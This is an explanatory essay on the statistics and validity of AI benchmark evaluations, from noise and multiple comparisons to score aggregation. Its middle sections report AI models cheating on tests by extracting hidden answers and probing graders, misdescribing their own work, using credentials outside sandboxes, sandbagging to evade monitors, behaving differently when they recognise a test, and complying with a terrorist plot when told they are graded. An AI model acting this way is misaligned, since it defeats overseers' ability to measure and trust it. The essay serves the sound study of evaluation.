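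Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation, partly because of rounding and the way servers batch requests. Small differences early in a task then led the agent to different solutions. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes a long office task in which one run earned 19 of 28 points and another earned none. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since doing so changes the model's behaviour and can make results vary more across questions.

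Running each item several times and averaging the scores makes it easier to tell a real difference from chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes two sources of noise, the variation among repeated answers to the same question and the choice of questions. Averaging reduces only the first, but Wang found that it is typically the larger one in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, the gap between unpaired scores from single runs must be about 11 points to be statistically significant, but 2 to 4 points are enough with pairing and averaging.

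But repeats can't replace new questions. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) ran each setting 64 times, using eight draws of the audit data with eight random starts each. Treating all 64 runs as independent would have made the intervals about half as wide as they should be.

The 3.3-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on harmful coding requests comes from 61 requests, each run ten times per model. If all 610 attempts per model were independent, the gap would be about 1.5 standard errors. If each model always gave the same answer to a given request, there would be only 61 independent observations per model, and the gap would be about half a standard error. The correct figure is between these two, and neither is large enough to support the claim that Haiku refuses more. A paired analysis might support it, but that requires the results for each request.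 Haiku 5.5's much larger lead over Haiku 4.5 is about 2.3 standard errors even with only 61 observations per model.

A single-attempt average also understates the danger from an attacker who can keep trying. One model in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, but 52.9% at least once in five attempts. It solved only 15.5% all five times, which is the figure that matters to a customer who needs reliable work.

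### Many comparisons at once

Suppose a team checks 40 metrics for regressions, and each check has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. Even if the new model is as good as the old one on every metric, the team will find two regressions on average. Blocking tests also raise false alarms, but when a team interprets mixed results, even a result that nobody planned to act on can start an argument.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 40 metrics, a regression counts only if its p-value is at most 0.05/40, or 0.00125. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm across the whole set to 5% or less. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction has a looser aim, which is to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5%. (The standard version assumes that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction.) The team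 sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one for which

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

and flags that result and every one before it.

Suppose seven of the 40 p-values are below 0.05. The fifth is for the four-point drop from the worked example. Its p-value is 0.019 because the team is now testing only for regressions.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Flagged by Bonferroni | Flagged by Benjamini-Hochberg |
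|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.00125 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.0025 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.00375 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.005 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.00625 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.0075 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.04 | 0.00875 | No | No |

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when the comparisons are correlated, as they are when many models or metrics share the same test items. Arawjo recommends methods such as Romano-Wolf, which account for these correlations and so miss fewer real differences.

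These corrections suit someone who wants to claim an improvement. A developer who tests 40 metrics and advertises the three best should have to show that those three results aren't due to chance, and missing a small real improvement because of the correction does little harm. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) uses a related correction in this way to compare automatic methods of grading radiology reports. The broad differences remained after the correction, but several of the leading methods had overlapping intervals.

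In a safety test, missing a real regression is worse than raising a false alarm. If a real regression has an expected size of 2.5 standard errors, an uncorrected check at the 5% level catches it about 80% of the time, but a Bonferroni correction across 40 metrics lowers that to about 30%. The correction also creates a bad incentive, because a developer can make any particular harm harder to flag by adding more metrics to the suite. A report of "no significant regressions after correction" may only mean that the team's threshold was too strict to detect any.

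A better procedure is to flag regressions without a correction and then test the flagged metrics again on new items. With two independent checks at the 5% level, the expected number of false regressions among 40 metrics falls from two to 0.1. Both checks detect the regression of 2.5 standard errors about 64% of the time, and more often if the second test is larger. For the most serious harms, the team can use the margin rule from the previous section, which requires evidence that the model is not much worse. If the model has to pass every such test, the team needs no correction to limit the risk of approving a bad model, because a bad model would have to pass, by chance, the test that measures its defect.

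*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026), which covers comparisons before and after an update, also recommends setting the margin before seeing the results and allowing an "inconclusive" verdict. Without that third option, a team with too few items has to record a pass or a failure that its data can't support.

### How often reports give intervals

Many papers still don't report confidence intervals. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) reviews one narrow field, in which 12 of the 27 papers that evaluated a model gave neither confidence intervals nor significance tests for their headline results. Arawjo cites a broader count, in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. The two counts use different criteria, so they don't show a trend. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, also describes rigorous reporting as rare, even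 though it takes almost no extra work once the results exist.

One good exception is *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which publishes no ranking of the laboratories whose models it tested because nearly every difference between them on 41 items was within the noise. Neither its intervals nor the formulas above account for mistakes by the grader.

These counts all cover research papers rather than system cards, so they don't show how often developers give intervals when they release a model. If a system card gives only a pass rate and the number of independent items, a reader can still work out a rough interval. For a regression, *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* recommends that auditors publish the full paired counts. In the 200-item example, those are 170, 10, 2 and 18, and anyone could use them to repeat the test.

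## Checking what a pass or a failure shows

A difference between two models can be far too large to be due to chance and still come from a faulty test. If a test rejects correct answers, repeating it only makes the wrong result more precise. So even after ruling out chance, the team has to read individual test items and transcripts (the records of what the model did) to find out why the model passed or failed.

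### Whether the items are sound

A good model can fail an item because the reference answer is wrong or the question leaves out information the model needs. A weak model can pass because the test checks only part of the work or because the answer was in its training data.

Coding benchmarks have suffered from both problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped using the benchmark partly because models had seen tasks or solutions in training (contamination). OpenAI also reviewed the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

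Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests that graded them, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the second, five experienced software engineers assessed each task and formed their own view before looking at the filter's analysis. The first review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731) and the second found 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken.

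Most of the faults would cause a good solution to fail. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and some instructions pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. But other tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose these weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

The rough agreement between the reviews is reassuring, but both covered only the flagged tasks. Nobody reviewed the other 445 as closely, so the audit can't show how many faults the filter missed. OpenAI, which sells models that people judge by such benchmarks, also did all this work itself and reported no independent check.

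Models can pass broken tasks, so they don't automatically deserve extra credit for the broken 30%. A model with a pass rate of 80.3% passed 587 tasks. Even if it passed all 482 tasks that the engineers did not judge broken, at least 105 of its passes were on broken ones. Some of those may be good solutions that happened to satisfy a bad test, but others may be incomplete or memorized. A team therefore has to compare the instructions, reference answer and test for both the tasks the model passed and those it failed.

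### Whether the grader is right

The grader may be a program, a person or another AI model, and it can make mistakes even when the item is sound. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction $f$ of its runs. The grader catches a fraction $s$ of the bad runs and wrongly flags a fraction $w$ of the good ones, so the share of runs it flags is

$$f_{flagged} = fs + (1-f)w$$

If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, a grader that catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 2% of good ones will flag about 2.9% of all runs. The reported rate is nearly three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the flags are false alarms. A model could fail a strict pass mark because of these false alarms alone.

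The team can correct the measured failure rate with $f = (f_{flagged} - w)/(s - w)$, where $s$ is the share of bad runs that the grader flags and $w$ is the share of good runs that it wrongly flags. To estimate $s$ and $w$, the team needs people to label a sample of runs, including some that the grader didn't flag. If people recheck only the flagged runs, they will remove the false alarms but never find the misses. With a grader that catches 30% of a subtle kind of lying, the measured rate of that lying will then be only 30% of the true rate. The team should also estimate $s$ and $w$ separately for each model. If the new model's longer answers raise $w$ to 4% from the old model's 2%, the new model will seem to have regressed when only its style has changed.

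Human reviewers can also be wrong about the grader. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt models to cheat, and found almost no cheating in most of them. Where the grader had flagged cheating, Fable's explanations misdescribed its solutions, giving different numbers from those in its code, but were so plausible that peralice first suspected bugs in the grader. Reviewers therefore need to check a model's account of its work against the files and logs.

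### Whether the model reached the answer legitimately

A model that copies the answer from a hidden file can pass without having the skill being tested. But a team that marks every shortcut as a failure may fail a model that could have solved the task honestly or that used a method the instructions allowed.

METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a human would need, rather than how long the model runs. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

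METR detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon under three scoring rules.

| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
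|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The 11.3-hour figure is an estimate of what Sol achieved within the rules. It may be too low as a measure of skill, because a model that cheats on a task might also be able to do it without cheating. The figure of over 270 hours may be too high, because it counts answers Sol found by exploiting the test as successes. It is also far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

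Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. The first has the narrowest interval, but that interval covers only sampling error, not uncertainty about how to score cheating. METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It reasonably based this conclusion on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on the time-horizon test. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR said the review had not changed its conclusions.

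Closing the loophole and rerunning the affected tasks is better than any of the scoring rules. The team should also check whether the instructions clearly ruled out the shortcut, because METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

### Whether elicitation was adequate

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance during a test. If the model runs out of time, lacks a tool or refuses to answer, it may fail a task it could have done. The failure then makes the model look less capable than it is, or safer than it is if the skill is dangerous. A team can also put in more effort than is realistic for the question, as when specialists tune the software around a model for weeks and get a score that ordinary customers won't match.

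A basic way to check a test setup is to reproduce somebody else's published result. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) used OpenAI's own agent software to reproduce the results OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. CAIS had also found and fixed several problems in its testing framework during the first large runs. Developers make such mistakes as well. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026, and on 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

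In long human trials, problems with tools are harder to separate from a model's own limits. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology tasks. No team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the teams had serious operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular products and tools and not necessarily to the model's ability. Anthropic also found weaknesses in Mythos itself, such as overestimating how new its ideas were. The low scores probably reflect both, and an evaluation team could learn more by fixing the tools and repeating part of the trial.

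Reviewers should check each failure for crashes, refusals and timeouts. They should also check whether the score keeps rising when the model gets more attempts or computing time. If it does, the score has not reached the model's limit. On a dangerous task, the team can count every refusal as a success to get a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

None of this helps much if a model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could sandbag without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra sandbags on its own initiative.

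thezvi suspects that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did hold back on biology tests. OpenAI's own results had fallen slightly on some of them, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Another evaluator, SecureBio, found a mixture of gains and losses. Sandbagging would explain this, but so would the simpler fact that the groups used different tests. The evaluators could get closer to an answer by running each other's tasks.

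### Whether the model recognised the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, was already common in 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* covers a study in which nine models tried to tell tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts. On transcripts of agents using tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All the models also labelled too much real use as tests. That October, Willison (2025) quoted the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to publish full results from scenarios meant to tempt a model into blackmail or attempted murder. Haiku had mentioned being tested so often that Anthropic did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real emergency.

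The late-2026 system cards report more evaluation awareness. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the figures for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair because readers who know only that awareness is common can't tell how far to discount a good score.

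Evaluation teams would want to check what one of Mythos 5.2's best results shows. Anthropic put the model in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment). The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in only 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Anthropic acknowledged that the model often suspects it is being tested, which makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The company said it also relies on monitoring during training, internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research.

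Awareness probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness scores in the audit, but Opus used outside credentials or files in only 3.3% of the sandbox scenarios. This comparison is only suggestive because the audit and the sandbox are different tests.

peralice measured the effect more directly by adding a sentence to one task, telling the model that it was in a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. For Fable 5.1 the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the effect is general, a low cheating rate on an obvious test says little about how Fable 5.2 behaves elsewhere.

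Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised it to add a similar warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also distinguished between a model that only reasons about how it will be graded and one that acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. thezvi quotes OpenAI's later finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness has already influenced behaviour test results.

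Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behavior in a safety test and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the gap as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The test measured whether models respected warnings they came across during a task. When a model correctly identified this purpose, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, but when it took the test to be about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time. Presumably it treated the warning as a trick and ignored it.

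Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Stating that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right objective and naming the wrong one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. This may be compatible with what peralice found, since the added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured. The real and test situations matched only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Still, a team whose model gets a bad behaviour score should check what purpose the model inferred for the test before concluding that it would behave badly in use.

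Teams can reasonably start by comparing the runs in which a model mentioned a test with those in which it didn't. However, the two groups differ in other ways, because the most artificial scenarios are often also the most extreme. Running the same scenario with different stated purposes and comparing the results with records of real use is more informative. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic accepted that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

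This also makes improvement harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious misbehaviour. If future models show much less misbehaviour, METR may become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

### Whether the test measures the quality it is named for

A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the quality it is supposed to measure. The warnings test partly measured how well models guessed its purpose, so a careful model could fail it. If a coding benchmark's answers have leaked, its scores partly measure memory, and a model that programs poorly could pass.

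How developers choose test items can also distort comparisons between models. For one of Astra's jailbreak tests, OpenAI used attacks that other models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. The earlier models refused less often than Astra, as OpenAI said it expected. But a new model that was no more robust could also score higher than they did, because the attacks weren't designed to defeat it. OpenAI's second test is better evidence because its attackers adapted to whichever model they faced, and Astra improved on the earlier models there too.

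Teams can check a test by running it on a model with a known fault. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* discusses an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a version of Claude on badly made tasks that encouraged cheating. The resulting model hacked and cheated on graded work, but did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. Those tests may measure something worthwhile, but a team that treated them as a measure of general alignment would have approved a model that cheated on graded work. Researchers could also get the model to do things it otherwise refused, such as helping with a terrorist plot, by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

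### Why failing to show a dangerous skill is weaker evidence

If a model completes a dangerous task and the team has ruled out cheating and grading errors, the model can do that task. If it fails, it may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, had poor tools, needed another attempt or deliberately underperformed.

Suppose a team thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous skill. A model with the skill passes the test 60% of the time, because elicitation is mediocre, and a model without it passes 2% of the time by luck or error. After a pass, the probability that the model has the skill rises from 50% to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.02), or about 97%. After a failure, it falls only to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.98), or about 29%.

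Suppose better elicitation raises the pass rate of a model with the skill to 95%. A pass is hardly more informative than before, but a failure lowers the probability that the model has the skill to about 5%. A developer who wants to use a low score as evidence of safety therefore has to show that it tried hard to get a high one.

### Inspecting passes and failures in the same way

People tend to look harder at results they don't like, so the team needs a procedure that treats both kinds alike.

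1. Before seeing the scores, decide how many passes and how many failures to inspect for each model, then choose them at random.
2. Mix the transcripts and hide the model's name and the grader's verdict. Reviewers first decide for themselves whether the model passed.
3. Check the item, the grade, the route to the answer, the elicitation and any signs of evaluation awareness in every transcript. Construct validity concerns the whole test, so the team can assess it once.
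4. If an item is faulty, repair or remove it for every model, including those that passed it.
5. Use the sample to estimate how many errors remain among the results that nobody inspected, and recalculate the scores.

In the previous section, the new model passed 172 of 200 items and the old model passed 180. Suppose the team inspects only the new model's 28 failures and finds that 8 should have been passes. Its score rises to 180, and the regression disappears. But suppose the team also inspects 28 of the passes and finds that 2 should have been failures. At that rate, about 12 of the 172 passes are wrong, and the corrected score is about 168, lower than the original 172.

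A sample of 28 is too small to settle the matter, because 2 errors are compatible with anywhere from about 3 to 39 false passes in total. There are only 172 passes, so the team could inspect them all. It would then also have to inspect the old model's 180 passes, which may include just as many false ones.

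## Combining scores from many tests

After the team corrects its scores, it may still have dozens for each model, and someone will want to know which model is best overall. Requiring a model to pass every test can stop a release, but it doesn't rank the models that pass. To rank them, the team needs a rule for combining the scores themselves, and reasonable rules can rank different models first using the same results.

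### Four rules and three models

Suppose three models take five tests, each with a maximum score of 100.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 98 | 62 | 62 | 40 |
| B | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| C | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 50 |

A higher score is better on all five tests. If one of them measured a dangerous skill, the team would have to reverse its scale before combining the scores. In the formulas below, $s_{it}$ is the score of model $i$ on test $t$, $r_{it}$ is its rank on that test, and $T$ is the number of tests.

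| Rule | Formula | Order of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_{it}$ | A (72), C (69.2), B (68) |
| Average rank | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_{it}$ | C (1.6), then A and B (both 2.2) |
| Pairwise majority | $i$ beats $j$ if it scores higher on more tests than $j$ does | C, B, A |
| Worst score | $\min_t s_{it}$ | B (68), C (50), A (40) |

Model A has the best mean score, but each of its rivals beats it on three of the five tests. Model C also beats model B on four of the five.

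The mean is a good guide if tasks arrive in roughly the same proportions as the tests and a gain on one kind of task makes up for a loss on another. For example, a company might use a model to draft five kinds of routine document and have an employee check every draft. If the scores are success rates, the company would get the most usable drafts from model A.

B would be the best choice if the scores were refusal rates for five kinds of dangerous request. An attacker who picked each model's weakest area would succeed 60% of the time against A and 32% against B.

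C suits an organisation that must pick one assistant for five equally important departments, each of which cares about a different test. C would win a majority vote against either rival. However, the two departments that would have preferred A lose 24 points each, and a majority vote doesn't reflect the size of these losses.

Average rank is useful when the tests have different units, because it avoids having to decide how many seconds of delay equal a point of accuracy. Unless there are ties, it gives the same order as mean win rate, the average share of rivals that a model beats. But the order of two models can depend on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose A's developer enters two weaker versions of A, one scoring 90, 90, 55, 55 and 35 and the other 85, 85, 50, 50 and 30. Both lose to A on every test, but they push C down two places on each of tests 1 and 2. C's average rank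 worsens from 1.6 to 2.4 while A's stays at 2.2, so A now comes first.

### Indices of underlying ability

These rules become awkward when the models have taken different tests, as often happens when researchers compare models released years apart. The research organisation Epoch AI deals with this in its Epoch Capabilities Index by borrowing from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who had answered different exam questions. The index gives each model an ability $C_i$ and each test a difficulty $D_t$ and a slope $\alpha_t$. The expected score, as a fraction of the maximum, is

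$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_t(C_i-D_t)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Each test also has a slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with ability. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the collected scores.

Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one a difficulty of 2, both with a slope of 1. One model scores 88% on the easy test, which implies an ability of about 2. Another scores 73% on the hard test, which implies an ability of about 3, so it ranks higher despite its lower score. Researchers can compare the two models, which have no test in common, because they estimate the difficulties from other models that took both tests. Linking tests this way lets researchers use the index to track how fast AI is progressing even after the older tests are saturated.

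The method assumes that one ability explains most of the differences between models. That is often a fair approximation for capability tests. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that benchmark results often vary along only a few dimensions, and sometimes nearly one. But a single ability can't describe a model like A, which is excellent on two tests and poor on another, so the team should also check how far each score falls from the index's prediction. There is also no reason to expect skill at mathematics to predict whether a model will refuse to write malware, so adding behaviour tests to the index would make it harder to interpret without making it a measure of safety.

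The index also does not account for what a particular user needs. The tests that most sharply separate strong models from weak ones tend to influence the estimates most, whether or not they resemble the user's work.

### Arrow's theorem and consistent rankings

It would be convenient to have a rule that avoided all these problems. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no such rule exists for elections, and his theorem carries over to AI models if each test counts as a voter that ranks them. With at least three models and two tests, no rule for turning the tests' rankings into an overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

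- It produces a complete and consistent ranking from every possible combination of test rankings.
- If every test ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each test orders those two models.
- No single test always decides the overall ranking.

Average rank fails the condition that only the two models' own order should matter, as the two weak copies of A showed. Pairwise majority meets that condition but can produce a cycle, in which each model loses to another. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from HELM, a framework that records several metrics for each model. They use its results on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Each model therefore loses to one of the others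 by two metrics to one, so the three can't be ranked consistently. Searching through different combinations of metrics, the researchers found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

The theorem doesn't cover the mean, because the mean uses the size of each score as well as the ranking. When models are ranked by their mean score, adding a third model never changes the order of the other two. But a team that uses the mean has to assume that a point on one test is worth as much as a point on another.

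Arrow required a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, but real test results are not arbitrary. Gordienko and colleagues examined three conditions under which pairwise majority always gives a consistent ranking and meets the rest of Arrow's requirements. The voters in their main analysis are metrics, such as accuracy and speed, but the same reasoning applies to tests.

- **Single-peaked rankings.** Someone can arrange the models in a line so that each metric has one favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. This guarantees a consistent result if the number of metrics is odd.
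- **Group-separable rankings.** In any set of three or more models, some group always stays together, so that each metric puts the whole group either above or below all the others. Here too the number of metrics must be odd.
- **Near-agreement.** The rankings from any two metrics differ on the order of at most one pair of models.

The three-model example is single-peaked if the models are placed in the order A, C, B. Tests 1 and 2 favour A, tests 3 and 4 favour C, and test 5 favours B, and in each test the scores fall as one moves away from the favourite. C wins the majority vote because it is the middle of the five favourites in this order. The example is also group-separable, since A always comes first or last. It doesn't satisfy near-agreement, because tests 1 and 3 disagree about how A compares with C and also about how A compares with B.

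To find out how often real results meet the conditions, Gordienko and colleagues combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics from HELM, for 3,486 settings. At least one condition held for all 57 subjects in 46.5% of the settings. Consistent rankings were more common, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of the individual comparisons, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

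Four of the six metrics were slightly different ways of checking whether an answer was correct, so they tended to agree. The majority ranking was always consistent with three accuracy metrics, but only 80.84% of the time with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. Consistency is therefore less common when a team has to trade one quality against another, which is when it most needs an aggregation rule. Most of the model sets contained only three to five models, and the conditions held less often for larger sets.

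Results on OpenML, a collection of machine learning datasets, were much more mixed. Only four of the 80 datasets met one of the conditions, although 40 gave a consistent majority ranking. On another 21, one model beat every other even though the full ranking contained a cycle. For the remaining 19, the researchers suggest finding the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside it. This produced a useful shortlist for 18 of those datasets, and a team could choose from it according to its own priorities.

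### How stable rankings are

Researchers were worried about unstable rankings before today's models existed. For *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues recalculated the results of more than 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests. The 70 possible combinations of four tests produced six different winners, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings of the top three models disagreed with one another. On another benchmark, Long Range Arena, leaving out one test was enough to change the winner.

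Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, kept the tests fixed and tried eight aggregation rules from voting theory. On GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, the human baseline rose 13 places to second when the researchers counted only how often each competitor came first. On SuperGLUE, three of the rules moved humans to first place, ahead of the model that led by mean score. Many people at the time took high averages on these benchmarks as a sign that models had overtaken humans, but that conclusion depended partly on the aggregation rule.

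These benchmarks are long out of date, but Oh found similar instability in ten public leaderboards from 2025. For each pair of leading models, Oh checked whether the one with the better mean won on more than 60% of the tests, whether its lead was more than a fifth of the standard deviation of the two models' score differences across tests, and whether it would still lead after any fifth of the tests was removed. The share of pairs that failed at least one check ranged from 39% on MMLU to 75% on a set of time-series forecasting tasks. About three in five pairs in the forecasting set failed the 60% check.

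A's lead over C fails all three checks. A wins only two of the five tests, its 2.8-point lead is about 0.14 standard deviations, and A would fall behind C without test 1.

Some instability among leading models is unavoidable, because models of nearly equal quality easily swap places. Oh found the highest failure rates on MMLU among the top ten models, where close comparisons are common. Using more tests of the same kind didn't help much, since the failure rate was about the same with seven of MMLU's subjects as with all 57. A check can also fail when the evidence is strong. If model A really is better at two kinds of task and worse at three, more data will only confirm it. Oh mainly objects to calling such a model "state of the art" without mentioning the tests it lost.

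Developers can also change a ranking deliberately. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tests a developer would have to include in a model's training data to put it at the top of a leaderboard. They assumed the model would then get a perfect score on those tests and its other scores wouldn't change. In the three-model example, B's developer would need only one test, because a score of 100 on it would raise B's mean from 68 to 74.4, ahead of A.

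The researchers repeated the calculation for every model on two real leaderboards. The figures below are medians.

| Rule | Share of MMLU's 57 subjects needed | Share of BIG-Bench Hard's 24 tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | 54% |
| Median | 40% | 50% |
| Pairwise majority | 51% | 50% |
| Mean win rate | 78% | 92% |

Mean win rate was the hardest to manipulate because a model has to overtake its rivals on many tests rather than gain a lot on a few. But the medians describe typical models, and the developers with the strongest motive to cheat usually have models near the top already. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 1% of the models could reach first place under the mean by cheating on five tests or fewer, compared with 0.5% under mean win rate and 0.3% under pairwise majority. These figures also assume that cheating produces perfect scores, which makes manipulation look easier than it is.

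More importantly, the calculation covers only one kind of manipulation. A developer who can enter weaker copies of a model, as in the example with A, can improve the model's position under mean win rate without training on any test. HELM first used mean win rate, partly because its tests had different metrics. In 2025 a newer version, HELM Capabilities, switched to the mean score because win rates depended on which models were compared and small score differences could affect them too much. An internal team that controls both the tests and the list of models can worry less about cheating, but it should still settle the list before seeing the scores if it plans to use average ranks or win rates.

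### Whether identical scores can call for opposite decisions

A fourth model that scored 72 on all five tests would have the same mean as A. If the team required at least 60 on every test, it would accept the fourth model and reject A. The team would need the five separate scores to make that decision, since the means are identical. Sometimes even those aren't enough, because the decision depends on something nobody measured.

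Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, turn this into a test of the benchmark itself. Let $E(x)$ be the benchmark's results for a candidate $x$, and let $D(x)$ be the correct decision about it. The benchmark is complete for that decision if

$$E(x) = E(y) \quad \text{implies} \quad D(x) = D(y)$$

for every pair of candidates. If two candidates have identical results but need opposite decisions, no rule that uses only those results can get both right. Changing from a mean to a majority vote, or adjusting the weights, therefore can't help. The team needs another measurement.

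Their clearest example comes from Tox21, a public dataset on the toxicity of chemicals. The researchers grouped compounds that had identical results on seven laboratory tests, then compared the compounds in each group on an eighth test, SR-p53, which stood in for the decision. They found that 97.9% of the compounds were in groups with mixed SR-p53 results. Nearly every compound therefore had the same seven results as another compound that called for the opposite decision.

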